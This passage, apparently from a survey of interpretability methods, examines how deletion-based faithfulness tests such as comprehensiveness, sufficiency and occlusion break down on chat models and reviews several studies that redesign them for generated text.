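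They also trained a sparse autoencoder on both checkpoints. Of the 20 features whose activation changed most, eight had become weaker, including one for confusion and mood symptoms and one for acute injuries and burns. None of the eight was among the 20 most active features of the fine-tuned model. This is partly by construction, since a ranking by activation is bound to miss features that training has suppressed. But many people would use such a ranking to look for an explanation, and they would miss the weakened injury feature.

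In a causal test, patching the original model's hidden states into the third-to-last layer of the fine-tuned model raised that model's rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 20.4). The same patch had no significant effect at an early layer or in the control model.

The original model here was already a chat model, so the example shows how to study a narrow fine-tune, not how base models differ from chat models. The argument about reference points applies to both cases. A researcher can use a chat model alone to test an explanation of why it gave a particular answer, but also needs the base model to test whether instruction tuning produced the behavior.

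### A procedure for checking transfer

Suppose an evaluator has found five attention heads that make a base model answer from the prompt rather than from what it learned in training, and wants to use them to explain a chat model's answers.

1. State the finding as a prediction about behavior, for example that suppressing these heads makes the model follow the prompt less often.
2. Write each test input in two formats, as plain text to continue and as a user's question inside the chat template. Run both models on both formats, and score the same two answers each time. The base model may handle the template badly, but without that run a difference in format can look like an effect of tuning.
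3. Suppress the same five heads in each model, without selecting them again. Then select five heads afresh in the chat model, using separate prompts in the chat format, and suppress those for comparison.
4. Repeat the intervention with random sets of five heads from the same layers. For a probe, use random directions of the same length, and for a dictionary feature, other features that are active about as often. Pandere and colleagues used ten random sets. Beating all ten would happen by chance one time in eleven, so 19 sets are the minimum for a 5% level.
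5. Report each effect both in percentage points and as a share of the starting rate, since a chat model that rarely shows the behavior has little room to fall.

If the base model's heads work in the chat model on plain text but not inside the template, the finding describes how the chat model continues documents and should not be used to explain its replies to users. If only the newly selected heads work, the behavior now depends on different components, and the evaluator should use those instead. If neither set beats random heads, the behavior may depend on more than five components in the chat model, and a larger set is worth trying before concluding that the circuit is gone.

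## What goes wrong when the standard deletion test is run on a chat model

Deletion tests suit a classifier because it returns a fine-grained probability for any text, even after words have been deleted. In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran several such tests on ChatGPT, which returned only text, and the results hardly distinguished one explanation from another. The study covers a single early chat model, so its scores are out of date, but some of the ways the tests failed also affect current models.

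### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Huang and colleagues drew 100 sentences at random from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews. ChatGPT gave each sentence a label, a confidence from 0 to 1, and an importance score from −1 to 1 for every word and punctuation mark. It wrote the word scores before the label under one of the two prompts described earlier, and after the label under the other. The researchers computed occlusion and LIME separately for each prompt, using the stated confidence as the model's output.

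Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they used three metrics. The top-word flip rate is how often deleting the highest-ranked word changes the label. The flip fraction is the share of words that must be deleted, in ranked order, before the label changes, so lower is better. The deletion correlation compares the ranking of the words with the ranking of their effects when each is deleted on its own.

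| Prompt and explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Top-word flip rate | Flip fraction | Deletion correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first: occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Scores first: LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Scores first: self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Label first: occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
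| Label first: LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Label first: self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 | −0.01 |

No method outperformed the others, and the self-explanations scored about as well as LIME. Yet any two methods differed strongly on which words mattered. With 100 reviews, flip rates of 0.18 and 0.16 differ by two reviews.

The last column suggests that the test itself was not working. Occlusion scores each word by the effect of deleting it alone, so its deletion correlation should be exactly 1, but it was 0.00 and −0.02. Huang and colleagues attribute this to ties, because most deletions changed nothing and they put tied words in random order. Ties alone would not usually lower the correlation this much. In an 18-word review where three words have distinct effects and fifteen have none, breaking ties randomly in both rankings still gives an average correlation of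 about 0.42. For the correlation to be zero, nearly all the words must have been tied in most reviews, or something else must have gone wrong in the calculation.

The researchers also had ChatGPT name only the most important words, roughly one in five, because explanations in ordinary conversation look more like that. These lists scored slightly better than LIME on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness.

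LIME was slow. Its standard software makes 5,000 damaged copies of each input. Huang and colleagues cut this to ten per token, an average of 183 calls, and one explanation still took about 20 minutes. At that speed, the default setting would take about nine hours. Keeping the prompt fixed added to the time, because ChatGPT wrote a full list of word scores for every damaged copy and the researchers used only the confidence. They suggested self-explanations as a faster substitute for LIME. But the similar scores are weak evidence that the two are equally good, because occlusion failed the same test by its own definition.

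Asking for an explanation also seemed to make the predictions worse. ChatGPT labelled 92% of the reviews correctly when it gave only a label and a confidence, 88% when it gave the label and then the word scores, and 85% when the scores came first. With the short lists, accuracy was 83% and 80% respectively. In the label-first cases, the instructions must have caused the drop, because the model gave the label before the explanation. The label-only prompt also lacked the sentence telling the model that a review need not make sense, so the comparison changes two things at once. The difference between 88% and 85% is only three reviews.

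### One review, word by word

Huang and colleagues give the full sequence of deletions for one review under the scores-first prompt:

| Token removed | What is left | Confidence | Fall from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One of the greatest family-oriented , fantasy-adventure movies ever . | 0.90 | |
| ever | One of the greatest family-oriented , fantasy-adventure movies . | 0.90 | 0.00 |
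| greatest | One of the family-oriented , fantasy-adventure movies . | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| family-oriented | One of the , fantasy-adventure movies . | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| fantasy-adventure | One of the , movies . | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| One | of the , movies . | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| . | of the , movies | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| movies | of the , | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| of | the , | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| the | , | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The falls add up to 2.30, so the mean over nine removals is about 0.26. If we stop after five removals, when half the tokens are gone, the mean for the same ranking is 0.14.

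Seven of the nine removals don't change the model's output. Four of those come at the end, when the output already favors neither label and there is no preference left to reduce. A classifier might behave the same way at that point. The other three come while the prediction is still positive. The input "One of the , movies ." still gets a score of 0.80, although every word of praise has been removed.

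The score therefore depends entirely on when "greatest" and "One" are removed. Suppose removing "greatest" causes a fall of 0.10 and removing "One" a fall of 0.30, whenever each is removed. If "One" is removed first and "greatest" second, the mean fall is 0.39. If they are the last two of the nine tokens removed, it is 0.06. An explanation that gave all ten tokens the same importance could get either result, depending on how the evaluator's software breaks ties.

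### Ties in the explanation

ChatGPT often gave several words in a review the same score. The reviews averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 2.72 distinct scores per review when it gave the scores before the label, and 5.69 when it gave the label first. In a review that includes "Ford deserves to be remembered at Oscar time", the scores-first prompt produced 1.0 for "wonderful", 0.5 for five words, zero for eleven tokens and −0.5 for "conflicted". These ties allow $5! \times 11!$ orders of removal, or about 4.8 billion. A test that removes the top three words must remove "wonderful" and two of the five tied words, and there are ten ways to choose those two.

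With the label-first prompt, ChatGPT gave "conflicted" +0.8 for the same review. Both prompts included an instruction to score the word's importance but defined negative numbers as negative sentiment, so ChatGPT may have scored importance under one prompt and sentiment under the other.

Finer scores would not necessarily have been better. When Huang and colleagues supplied examples with values such as 0.825, ChatGPT stopped rounding but copied scores from the examples. It gave "great" the same 0.825 in a new review and gave 0.033, the example score for "the", to 15 tokens, including "absolute" and "top". Because ChatGPT was imitating an attribution that someone else wrote, the extra decimal places do not make its scores measurements of the model.

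### Rounded confidence

The stated confidence was rounded too, which affects every method because the test measures changes in that confidence. Suppose a model's underlying confidence is 0.90 and each of ten words contributes 0.02. Deleting any one word lowers it to 0.88, which the model reports as 0.9. Each word therefore gets an occlusion score of zero, although deleting all ten lowers the confidence to 0.70.

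In the study, occlusion scores were exactly zero for 82.6% of words under the scores-first prompt and 54.5% under the label-first prompt. The model and the reviews were the same, so the difference comes from the prompt. When the scores come first, ChatGPT gives its confidence after writing a long list of numbers, and deleting one word removes only one entry from that list. This may be why the confidence changed less often, but the study did not test this explanation.

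It was also unclear what the confidence score meant. The prompt asked for confidence in the chosen label, but the flip formula counts anything above 0.5 as positive. ChatGPT labelled a review of a film whose star is in a coma throughout as negative, with a confidence of 0.700. Applied literally, the formula counts that correct answer as a mistake. Another negative review, beginning "A hideous, confusing spectacle", got 0.00, which makes sense only as a rating of how positive the review is.

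### Missing words that the model can guess

Huang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT often inferred the missing words and treated the gaps as minor typing errors. The example review fits this idea, because "one of the … movies" usually has a superlative in the gap, so the phrase still suggests praise without "greatest".

When the model can guess a deleted word from the rest of the sentence, a score of zero correctly measures the effect of deleting that word. It is a poor measure of whether the word mattered in the original sentence, where the model could read it and did not need to guess. Occlusion has the same problem when two words provide the same evidence. The problem is worse with a good language model, which can recover evidence from grammar and context as well as from synonyms. Comprehensiveness is then too low for every explanation, including a correct one.

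### Refusals

When a model declines to answer, the evaluator gets no result for that input. Suppose 100 damaged reviews lead to 10 changed labels and 20 refusals. The flip rate is 12.5% if the evaluator drops the refusals, 10% if they count as unchanged, and 30% if they count as flips. Dropping the refusals also skews the sample, since a model is more likely to decline the most badly damaged inputs, which are the ones where the explanation made the greatest difference to the text. The instruction that Huang and colleagues added to prevent refusals may also have encouraged ChatGPT to guess the missing words.

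### Unnatural inputs

The objection that Sundararajan and colleagues raised about mangled images applies here too. A single deletion can both raise the score by making the text strange and lower it by leading the model to guess. When deleting "One" lowers the confidence from 0.80 to 0.50, we can't tell from the table whether the model lost its last piece of evidence or the text stopped looking like a review.

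Shilpika and colleagues also note that deletion metrics give different results depending on whether the evaluator masks or replaces a word, so a comparison of methods has to use the same operation throughout. Two papers on natural-language explanations try to avoid damaging the text. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) has a second language model write more realistic edits, and *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) recommends contrastive tests such as paraphrasing, which keep the text closer to the model's usual inputs.

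### Answers that survive without the evidence

Sometimes an answer stays the same after a deletion because the model can produce it without the text. One reason is memorised knowledge, as Herrewijnen and colleagues pointed out, and it affects fact-checking as well as film reviews.

A model can also have a default answer that it gives to almost any input. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) found an example in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. They prompted chat models for rationales and compared these with rationales computed from the models' attention weights or gradients. In one task, the model had to decide whether the second sentence of a pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. In another, it had to read a short biography and choose which of five medical occupations the person had. The table shows the percentage of predicted labels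 that changed when they masked words in the input.

| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs: random words | 1.3 | 1.0 | 24.7 | 41.3 |
| Sentence pairs: words that people marked | 4.0 | 2.0 | 31.7 | 55.7 |
| Sentence pairs: all words | 2.3 | 0.3 | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Biographies: all words | 97.7 | 60.0 | 70.6 | 74.6 |

Llama-2 gave its original answer more than 99% of the time when both sentences were completely masked. Its accuracy on this task was close to chance, and it was strongly biased towards one label. In one example, most of the attribution for the answer "entailment" went to the word "entailment" in the instructions, not to the sentences. When Fayyaz and colleagues masked the instructions too, up to 100% of predictions changed. They identified label bias as the cause of the unchanged answers, and the experiment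 did not test for memory.

They concluded that the test is unreliable on off-the-shelf models with low accuracy, and fine-tuned the three open models on up to 5,000 labelled examples per task. After that, the labels did depend on the sentences. These are the flip rates for sentence pairs when each method could mask only as many words as people had marked:

| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
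|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 32.7 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| Prompted rationale, better of two prompts | 40.3 | 55.0 | 50.7 |
| Computed rationale, best of three methods | 52.7 | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| Words that people marked | 49.7 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| All words | 66.3 | 63.0 | 77.3 |

The last row gives the share of answers that change when the whole input is masked, and the other rows should be compared with it. This share need not be near 100%. If a model always gives the same label to a blank input, and its usual answers are spread evenly over three labels, masking everything changes two-thirds of them. For Llama-2, masking the computed rationales changed nearly the same share of answers as masking the whole input.

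Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that computed rationales are more faithful than prompted ones. The evidence is fairly good on sentence pairs, but it depends partly on choosing the best of three methods. Plain gradients beat the better prompt by 12 points on Mistral and 4 on Llama-3, and lost by a fraction of a point on Llama-2. There were only roughly a hundred biographies, so one point there is about one biography. On these, the best computed rationale won by about one point on Mistral and two on Llama-2, and lost by one on Llama-3.

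The comparison also favours computed rationales because the two kinds of rationale came from different prompts. The researchers derived the computed rationales from the prompt in which the model classified the sentences. For the prompted rationales, they used a separate prompt that supplied the label and asked for the words most relevant to the relationship between the two sentences. The model could answer this question about the task well without reporting anything about its earlier prediction.

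Fine-tuning seems to have made some of these answers worse. Agreement between Llama-3's prompted rationales and the words people marked fell from an F1 score of 43.1 to 30.0 out of 100, while random words scored 26.5. For one gradient method, agreement rose from 44.6 to 49.2. Fine-tuning therefore made the deletion test usable by making the chat model more like a classifier, so the results describe that new model instead of the assistant people talk to. Fayyaz and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unsettled whether perturbation tests measure faithfulness at all. They cite earlier work in which removing words and adding noise to hidden representations identified quite different sets of words as important.

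### What token probabilities fix

If the evaluator can read the probability of the label token directly, rounding disappears, along with nearly all ties in the model's output. Ties in a self-explanation remain, and so does guessing, but the evaluator can now measure and rank small effects that would appear as no change in a stated confidence.

Scoring with token probabilities makes refusals less visible but does not remove their effect. Suppose "positive" has a probability of 0.90 and "negative" 0.05. After a deletion they have 0.45 and 0.025, and most of the remaining probability goes to words that begin a refusal or a request for clarification. Comprehensiveness is then 0.45, a large drop, even though "positive" is still 18 times as likely as "negative". The contrastive scores described earlier would show no change between the two labels. Token probabilities also don't solve the problems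 of unnatural inputs, memorised answers or default labels, because in those cases the model's output itself has changed, or stayed the same, for the wrong reason.

Measuring comprehensiveness with model probabilities does not guarantee a large effect. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on five open language models before and after removing some of their attention layers. On reviews from the same treebank, LIME explanations of the intact models scored 0.35 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.39 for Qwen-3 4B, but about 0.11 for Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral. Those three scores are lower than both LIME scores for ChatGPT in 2023, though the set-ups differ because Tropeano and colleagues also scored and removed words of the task prompt.

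Llama-2 labelled 49% of these reviews correctly, no better than guessing between two labels. After 16 attention layers were removed, its accuracy was still 49%, but its comprehensiveness score had risen from 0.108 to 0.246. A high score therefore shows that the deleted words affected the output, but not that the model was using them to judge the review. Tropeano and colleagues also note that comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on the model's confidence, so a general loss of confidence lowers them even if the explanations are as good as before. This makes it unsafe to compare scores between models.

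### Is the practice at fault, or the model?

Huang and colleagues saw their results as a limitation of interpretability practice, not of ChatGPT. They argued that the model reasons somewhat like people do, and that no one could quantify the effect of removing one word from a twenty-word sentence. They therefore called for other ways of evaluating explanations, possibly with human subjects.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because a deletion test only compares the model's answers to two inputs and does not require the model to estimate the effect of the deletion. A psychologist could run the same test on people by showing each version of a review to a different group and counting how many call it positive. The effect of one word is well defined in that experiment, although measuring it may take many readers.

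The criticism of the rounded confidence is right, because the number was a poor measure and no explanation could have done well on a test that used it. It is also fair to blame the testing practice where the model guesses a missing word, since that is reasonable for a language model to do. But when Llama-2 gives the same answer with both sentences masked, the test correctly shows that the sentences did not matter. An explanation that cites words from them is unfaithful, however sensible the words. The test cannot show which of several such explanations is better, and the useful next step is to look at the instructions.

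Fayyaz and colleagues propose that low accuracy may explain the inconclusive results of earlier studies. Low accuracy cannot be the main explanation here, because ChatGPT was right on 85% to 88% of the reviews. The two studies found different faults, so an evaluator has to check both whether the output can register a small change and whether masking the whole input changes the answer.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

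Chat models still tend to round the confidence they state. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Llama 4 models, to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases, and its answer was right in 79% of those.

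The numbers did separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88, and they did so slightly more efficiently on a scale from 0 to 20. However, a deletion test needs to detect small differences between two versions of the same question, which is harder than telling easy questions from difficult ones. Smaller chat models do even worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), those with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether or not they are right, while the spread of their token probabilities is much more informative.

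The default-label problem was far smaller in Llama-3 than in Llama-2, so it probably affects fewer tasks in stronger models. Stronger models should also be better at guessing missing words, so single-word deletions would be less informative than they were in 2023. Refusals depend on how each developer trains its model, so an evaluator has to count them separately for each model.

Researchers still use the standard metrics, including Tropeano and colleagues and Shilpika and colleagues in 2026. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) extracts attributions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reports comprehensiveness as a share of the original probability. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 therefore counts as 0.33 instead of 0.30, so the paper's figures are not comparable with those of the original metric. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) includes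 a small experiment on prompted attributions from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. The measured faithfulness of these attributions fell on average after quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent challenge to the 2023 result. Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as two listings for one camera. In its tests of three language models on ten datasets, self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, and methods that perturb the input were significantly more trustworthy. Asked how they had arrived at their scores, the models gave answers that were largely inconsistent from one model to another.

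The task may suit deletion better than film reviews do, because some of the tests treat a whole database field as one feature, and a model cannot easily guess a missing product name from grammar. Teofili and colleagues also developed a hybrid method that starts its perturbations from the features a model names. Its explanations were nearly as good as those of the slower methods, with as little as a tenth of the computation.

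## Redesigning the deletion test for generated text

In the deletion test for a classifier, an evaluator deletes the words an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the predicted probability falls. To adapt the test to a chat model, the evaluator has to decide what to measure in a written answer, what to remove, what to leave in its place, and how to tell whether an explanation is good or only scored well by chance. Any of these decisions can change which explanation scores best.

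Suppose a chat model receives three sentences: (1) Mara's flight lands at 14:10. (2) The drive to her hotel takes an hour. (3) Mara is allergic to nuts. The user asks when Mara will reach her hotel, and the model answers "At about 15:10." The table gives the log-probability of that answer, summed over its tokens, for every subset of the sentences. The prompt always includes the question and the chat template. All the numbers are invented.

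| Sentences kept | Log-probability of "At about 15:10." |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −0.5 |
| 1, 2 | −0.6 |
| 1, 3 | −3.0 |
| 2, 3 | −5.5 |
| 1 | −3.1 |
| 2 | −5.6 |
| 3 | −6.4 |
| None | −6.5 |

### What to measure

To re-score an answer, the evaluator computes the log-probability of the original answer given the altered prompt. Without sentence 1, the log-probability falls from −0.5 to −5.5, so the probability of this exact answer drops from 0.61 to 0.004. To regenerate, the evaluator has the model write a new answer to the altered prompt and compares its meaning with that of the original. Without sentence 1, the model might write "That depends on when her flight lands."

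Re-scoring measures how much the removed text supported the exact wording of the original answer, while regenerating shows what the model would have told the user without that text. If removing sentence 3 made "Around ten past three" the most likely answer, the log-probability of "At about 15:10" would fall sharply, although the user would learn the same thing. Conversely, if an answer has a probability of 0.51 and its only rival has 0.49, a deletion that swaps the two values changes the most likely answer but lowers the original answer's log-probability by just 0.04.

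Re-scoring also keeps the generated prefix, which can hide an effect. If a long answer mentions 15:10 twice, the second mention stays likely after the deletion because the model can copy the first. The whole fall in log-probability then occurs at the first mention, and averaging over 40 tokens turns a fall of 4 into 0.1. Summing over the answer, or scoring only the statement in question, is better than averaging.

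Re-scoring is the natural choice for checking an attribution because it measures the same score that the attribution divided among the inputs, as Nguyen's contract requires. It also detects small effects without repeated sampling. Regenerating suits claims about behavior, such as "without this document, the assistant would have given different advice", and is the only option when an interface returns nothing but text.

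Shilpika and colleagues tried both measures on their seven prompts. They replaced each prompt token with its most likely alternatives, generated a response to each altered prompt, and counted how many responses matched the original word for word. Tokens with large re-scored effects, positive or negative, tended to produce more varied responses, so the two measures roughly agreed. However, exact matching counts a paraphrase as a change.

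A third possibility is to measure a decision, such as whether the model still answers "yes" or still refuses. This ignores differences in wording and is easy to interpret, but it misses any effect too small to reverse the decision. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measure whether the answer is correct, which they consider a more direct sign of knowledge than likelihood. This works well for finding the passages that help a model answer correctly, but less well for explaining one particular answer. If that answer is wrong, removing the passage that caused the error would raise accuracy.

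Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, show how much the choice of measure matters. They start from one target sentence $y_T$ in a response, and the explanation selects a set $x_S$ of prompt sentences. If $F$ measures how well a new response preserves the target, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = F(\text{LLM}(x_S),\, y_T), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = F(\text{LLM}(x \setminus x_S),\, y_T)$$

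The original versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure what is lost after deletion. These versions measure what remains, so higher sufficiency and lower comprehensiveness are better. The difference between the two scores summarises the result.

They tried three versions of $F$. In the first, a separate model judges whether the new response entails the target sentence. The second is the highest cosine similarity between the target and any sentence of the new response. Both need only text, so they work with closed models. The third re-scores the original target, scaled so that the full prompt gives 1 and an empty one gives 0. These are the gaps for biographies that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote from lists of facts:

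| How the explanation chose facts | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Re-scored log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping wording | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Rezaee and colleagues' trained interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama's self-explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Simple word matching had by far the largest gap on re-scoring but, apart from random selection, the smallest on entailment. The re-scoring result makes sense because a fact that shares its wording with the target makes those words more likely. Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the gold standard, partly because re-scoring favours explanation methods that use the same token probabilities.

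Their entailment score, however, can give partial credit for a fact that the biography omits entirely. Such a biography neither entails nor contradicts the fact, so the judging model should label the pair neutral. The formula ignores the neutral probability and divides the probability of entailment by the sum of the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. If the model assigns 0.02 to entailment, 0.96 to neutral and 0.02 to contradiction, the score is therefore 0.5.

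### What to remove

Deleting single words gives the most detailed results, but it also leaves the least natural text, and a chat model can often predict the missing word. Deleting a sentence removes a whole claim and leaves the rest readable, but it can still break a reference. Without sentence 1, the example starts with a drive to "her hotel" before it mentions Mara.

Removing a whole document is probably the most natural change for an assistant that answers from search results, since the set of documents already varies between requests. But this doesn't show which part of the document mattered. An evaluator can reasonably remove documents first, then sentences within the documents that had an effect, and words only if the question is about wording. If two documents contain the same fact, the evaluator also has to remove them together.

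The unit also affects comparisons between methods. To test token-level methods on sentences, Rezaee and colleagues summed the token scores within each sentence. When most scores are positive, longer sentences tend to get higher totals. Averaging would avoid this but dilute the effect of a single decisive word.

### What to put in its place

An evaluator can close the gap that a deletion leaves or fill it. Walker and Ewetz replaced each removed sentence with end-of-sequence tokens, which keeps the prompt the same length. Other studies use a mask symbol or set the word's embedding to zero. An evaluator can also substitute an ordinary sentence that lacks the relevant information. In the example, "Mara is flying in today" could replace sentence 1, but someone has to write such a substitute for every sentence and check that it is neutral for the question.

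Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unfamiliar some of these replacements are to two versions of Gemma-2b, one instruction-tuned and one fine-tuned to classify texts. They counted an altered film review as unfamiliar if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original reviews, so about 1% of unaltered reviews would also count. The ranges below cover three attribution methods used to choose which tokens to alter.

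| Replacement | Unfamiliar to the fine-tuned classifier (%) | Unfamiliar to the chat model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens erased | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| "Unknown" symbol | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |
| Mask symbol | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Attention to the tokens set to zero | 0.0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Fluent edits by another model | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |

For the chat model, masks were worse than deletion, and only fluent edits looked mostly normal. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to damaged inputs. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't teach a model about masks, so the classifier's low figures may instead mean that likelihood is a poor test of familiarity for that model.

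The fluent edits come from a second language model, the editor. An attribution method ranks the words, and the evaluator masks the top 10%. The editor receives the remaining text and the label that the model being explained ranked second, then fills the gaps to produce that label. If the answer does not change, the evaluator masks another 10%, up to half the text. The more faithful method needs fewer masked words to change the answer.

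On the fine-tuned classifier and one set of film reviews, single-token erasure needed 33% to 37% of the words, compared with 44% to 46% for random selection. Integrated Gradients and a Shapley-based method did about as well as random selection. The ranking of methods was consistent across three editors but changed considerably when masks or deletions replaced the edits.

A fluent edit adds new evidence as well as removing the old. If the editor replaces "superb" in a review with "dull", the test shows whether that change can reverse the model's answer. But a deletion score is meant to measure what the model would have done without "superb", and this test doesn't isolate that.

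*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for familiar inputs because of what readers expect from an explanation. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's summary, people want to know which features drive the model's decision, but scores from unfamiliar inputs partly reflect the model's priors instead of what it learned.

### Training the model to handle missing text

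Another remedy, which Hooker and colleagues suggested in 2019, is to retrain the model on partly erased inputs so that the test inputs no longer differ from the training data. Retraining for every explanation method takes a lot of compute. It also produces a new model, which may learn to use words that the original did not use.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) instead trains a single model on both intact and masked texts before explaining it. A model given only masks has no information about the text, so it can do no better than always predicting the most common class. Conventionally fine-tuned models did worse than that, which shows that masks disrupted their predictions. Models trained with masking did not have this problem. They were as accurate on intact texts as the conventional models but needed roughly twice as many passes through the training data, and training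 was unstable on two reasoning tasks. The paper tested classifiers built on models that fill in blanks, not chat models.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the same idea into a definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful for a given model, set of interventions and tolerance $\xi$ if it meets two conditions:

1. Agreement: the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within $\xi$. If $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the output's logit and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change that the scores imply, then $|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \leq \xi$.
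2. Validity: the model has trained on inputs altered in this way, or its training has explicitly prepared it for them.

The first condition works equally well with log-probabilities. In the example, removing one sentence at a time gives scores of 5.0, 2.5 and 0.1. These scores predict single removals perfectly because they are the results of those removals. Adding the scores for sentences 1 and 2 gives a predicted fall of 7.5 when both are removed, but the actual fall is 5.9. The error of 1.6 exceeds a tolerance of 1, so the scores fail, and only an intervention that was not used to compute them could show this.

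The second condition is stricter than most published tests. A chat model that generates text from left to right has usually not trained on prompts with random words missing, so deleting single words fails the condition. Leaving out a document probably meets it if the model's training included prompts with varying sets of documents. An evaluator without access to the training data can at least compare the likelihood of altered and unaltered prompts, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did, and reject a replacement that makes most prompts look unfamiliar.

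Madsen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to satisfy the condition. It is a diffusion language model that learns to restore randomly hidden tokens, so a mask is a normal input. They report that its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. A model of this size can therefore satisfy the condition without a large loss in performance, but this approach doesn't help with models already in use.

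It also does not stop the model from guessing the hidden tokens. A model trained to restore such tokens should be particularly good at this, so comprehensiveness can still come out too low.

### Comparing explanations that keep the same amount of text

An explanation that selects more words has an advantage on sufficiency, because a model with more of the prompt is more likely to give the same answer. DeYoung and colleagues dealt with this by fixing how many words to delete. Newer "soft" metrics instead keep each word with a probability equal to its score, so they keep most of the prompt when an explanation gives every word a high score.

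*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) measured this bias on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients and two other gradient methods kept 18 to 21. On the uncorrected measure of sufficiency, random scores got 0.132, higher than all seven real methods except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which got 0.138 and kept 62 words.

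Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $s_i$ the score of word $i$. Suppose one explanation scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65 (again, invented numbers). Uncorrected, they keep 1.5 and 2.4 words on average. With a target of 0.3, the first needs $\alpha \approx 2.74$ and becomes 0.75, 0.15 and 0.00. The second needs $\alpha \approx 7.58$ and becomes 0.68, 0.18 and 0.04. Both now keep 0.9 words on average, and the order of the words has not changed.

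The full test has four steps:

1. For each target from 0.05 to 0.95, in steps of 0.05, transform the scores.
2. For sufficiency, keep each word's embedding with a probability equal to its new score and set the others to zero. For comprehensiveness, use one minus the score. Repeat with 15 random draws.
3. Measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move from $p_j$ to $p'_j$ using the Hellinger distance, $H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_j (\sqrt{p_j} - \sqrt{p'_j})^2}$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.
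4. Compare this with $H_0$, the distance when every embedding is zero. Comprehensiveness is $H/H_0$, and sufficiency is $(H_0 - H)/H_0$, or zero if that is negative. Then take the area under each curve.

Huang and Chan ran this on two chat models and five datasets. These are averages over the datasets, and higher is better for both measures:

| Method | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
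|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |

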